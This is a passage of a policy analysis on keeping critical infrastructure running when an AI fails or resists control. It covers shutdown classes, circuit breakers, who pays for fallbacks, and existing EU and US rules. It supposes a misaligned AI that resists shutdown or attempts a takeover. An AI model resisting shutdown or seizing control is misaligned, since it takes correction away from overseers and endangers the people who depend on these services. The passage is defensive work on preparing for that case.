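| 0 | Automatic kill switches and points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems | Disruption at no more than one facility |
| 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators and division of national networks | Network shutdowns and loss of computing power | Possibly severe economic damage and broken supply chains |
| 2 | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries | Shutdown of power and production | Loss of medical care, food and water, probably for billions of people |

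Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidents. These trip automatically and reset quickly, like the rules that halt share trading when prices plunge. If an AI resists, people should escalate deliberately and keep each measure in place until they have confirmed that the threat is gone. The dispatch AI in the heatwave would normally call for a Class 0 response, but it might need Class 1 if every grid on a continent ran the same model.

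Circuit breakers suit the lowest class best because of false alarms. If one trips wrongly twice a year at $100,000 a time, the operator can absorb the loss. A Class 2 breaker that tripped wrongly only once in 1,000 years would still cost an average of $5 billion a year if each mistake did $5 trillion of damage. Gruetzemacher also wants a broken circuit breaker to leave the AI disconnected. That is a sensible default for a data centre, but disconnecting the AI could black out a grid that has no fallback.

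The proposal leaves out detection and verification, even though staff can't choose between its two columns until they know whether the AI is resisting. It also suggests waiting to use each class of response until an incident has done about as much damage as that response would cause, which could be too late. Suppose the damage starts at $1 million and doubles every day, and a Class 1 response costs $1 billion. Under this rule, staff would act on about the tenth day. If the damage was always going to keep doubling, waiting would add nearly $1 billion of harm without avoiding the cost of the response.

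Better preparation would make the whole scale less dangerous to use. If a country has food stocks and can run its hospitals through a network shutdown, Class 1 does less harm and leaders will be more willing to order it. Gruetzemacher thinks preparation might also deter an AI from attempting a takeover, but this is more speculative because it assumes the AI calculates its chances of success.

### Why operators spend too little

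Companies that would bear only part of the loss must do most of this preparation. Suppose a fallback costs a grid operator $5 million a year and reduces the expected harm from blackouts by $20 million a year. Society gains $15 million, but if the operator bears only 10% of the harm, through lost sales and compensation, the fallback saves it just $2 million. The operator will buy the fallback voluntarily only if it bears more than a quarter of the harm.

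This weakens Jackson's argument that resilience can give a company a competitive advantage, because a company gains none from preventing losses that fall on other people. The problem is worse between neighbouring grids, because an operator that keeps its own reserves also protects the grids around it, and their operators have no reason to pay for that protection.

A government could make the operator liable for more of the damage. That works for moderate losses, but a company worth $2 billion can't pay for most of a blackout that does $10 billion of harm. For rare disasters, it is probably better to require the operator directly to keep and test a fallback. The regulator could let the operator recover the cost from its customers. If the fallback cost $5 million a year, each of two million households would pay $2.50 a year.

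Only a government can rank customers across a whole country by priority or arrange mutual help with neighbouring states, and taxpayers would have to fund a national team to analyse AI failures. It makes most sense for developers to pay for reliable logs and for keeping old versions of a model available. *The Invisible Backbone*, from the US advocacy group ARI, argues that no company can defend alone against flaws that spread through shared AI models. It proposes that the president designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector and that Congress authorise security baselines for it.

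### Which duties are already law

The table compares the main existing measures by whether they make anyone able to run a service without its AI.

| Measure | Who it covers | Binding? | Duty to manage without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Suppliers and users of AI safety components in infrastructure | Yes, once its high-risk rules apply | None, though people must be able to stop the AI |
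| EU resilience directives (NIS2 and CER) | Operators of essential services | Yes, through national laws | A general duty to plan for continuity |
| US defence act, section 1533 | Pentagon | Yes | None stated |
| US defence act, section 1535 | Pentagon | Yes, until the end of 2027 | None, but a committee must study human override |
| US defence act, section 6603 | US intelligence agencies | Yes | None, as it concerns testing |
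| NIST's AI risk framework | Any organisation | No | Recommends a way to disengage a failing AI |
| White House accord | Six AI companies | No | None |

The EU AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in electricity, gas, heating, water, road traffic or critical digital infrastructure. Its high-risk rules cover testing, record-keeping and human oversight, and require suppliers to report a serious, irreversible disruption of infrastructure within two days. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for infrastructure.

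The rules may also not cover the dispatch AI. The Act's introductory text describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure but aren't necessary for it to function. A system that detects dangerous water pressure clearly fits that description, but an AI that schedules every power station is arguably part of how the grid functions, so a lawyer could claim that it isn't a safety component.

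The EU's resilience laws don't depend on such definitions. The cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires essential operators to plan for continuity and crisis management, and to send an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident. The Critical Entities Resilience (CER) directive gave governments until July 2026 to name their critical operators. An operator named at the deadline has until about the middle of 2027 to put its resilience measures in place. Neither directive requires operators to test whether they can work without AI, but an operator that couldn't would find it hard to claim it had a continuity plan.

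The United States has been slower to require reports from infrastructure operators. A 2022 law, CIRCIA, calls for operators to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA expected to finish the detailed rule by September 2026, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026), but in November it was still awaiting White House review (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). US law also defines a cyber incident as something that happens "without lawful authority", so a regional blackout caused by a misaligned AI using only the permissions its operator gave it might not count.

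### Military exemptions and the US defence act

The EU AI Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and NIS2 leaves out public bodies that work in defence. So neither law covers a European army's targeting AI, but a power company that buys the same model for its grid might have duties under both.

The US Congress sets rules for military AI in its yearly National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), requires the Pentagon to create a standard way to assess AI models by June 2027 and to assess all its major AI systems by January 2028. The Pentagon's new Barrier Removal Board can't waive these requirements because they are law. But the Pentagon wants to deploy new models within 30 days of their release, so it could deploy and replace many of them before finishing the first assessments.

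The definition of a major system is a bigger problem because it covers only systems with at least 500 users a year, and the number of users is a poor guide to how much authority a system has. Maven qualifies with more than 100,000 users, but an air defence AI with 300 trained operators would not, even if it could fire missiles.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) requires a committee of senior defence officials to plan for AI more advanced than any that exists today. The committee's strategy must consider how people could override such systems. It must report to Congress by 31 January 2027, with the unclassified part of the report open to the public. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* requires testing standards in proportion to risk, but only for the intelligence agencies. Drafts of the next defence act include provisions on autonomous weapons and buying AI, according to the research institute LawAI.

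### Voluntary commitments

The US standards agency NIST publishes the best-known voluntary guide, its AI Risk Management Framework of 2023. It recommends that organisations assign someone to disengage or deactivate an AI that isn't performing as intended. The shift supervisor needs exactly this, but no organisation is required to provide it. A presidential order of June 2026 also set up a clearinghouse where agencies and infrastructure operators can choose to work together to find and fix software flaws (CGTN, 2026).

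The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, applies to developers. The companies agreed to control and monitor their models, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor and give oversight to an independent board committee. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called it morally binding. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, signed it but called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

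In December the companies added deadlines. They are to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of that month, and have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Good audits would lower the chance that a utility buys a misaligned model, but they would not reduce the harm from switching one off.

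*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. The newest American measures fit that description, since they mostly concern testing and auditing models. Resilience is less neglected in the power grid, where operators have practised black starts and moves to backup control centres for years because regulators require it. Those regulators could also test the fallback for AI failure at little cost by requiring operators to disconnect the AI during their annual control-centre test.
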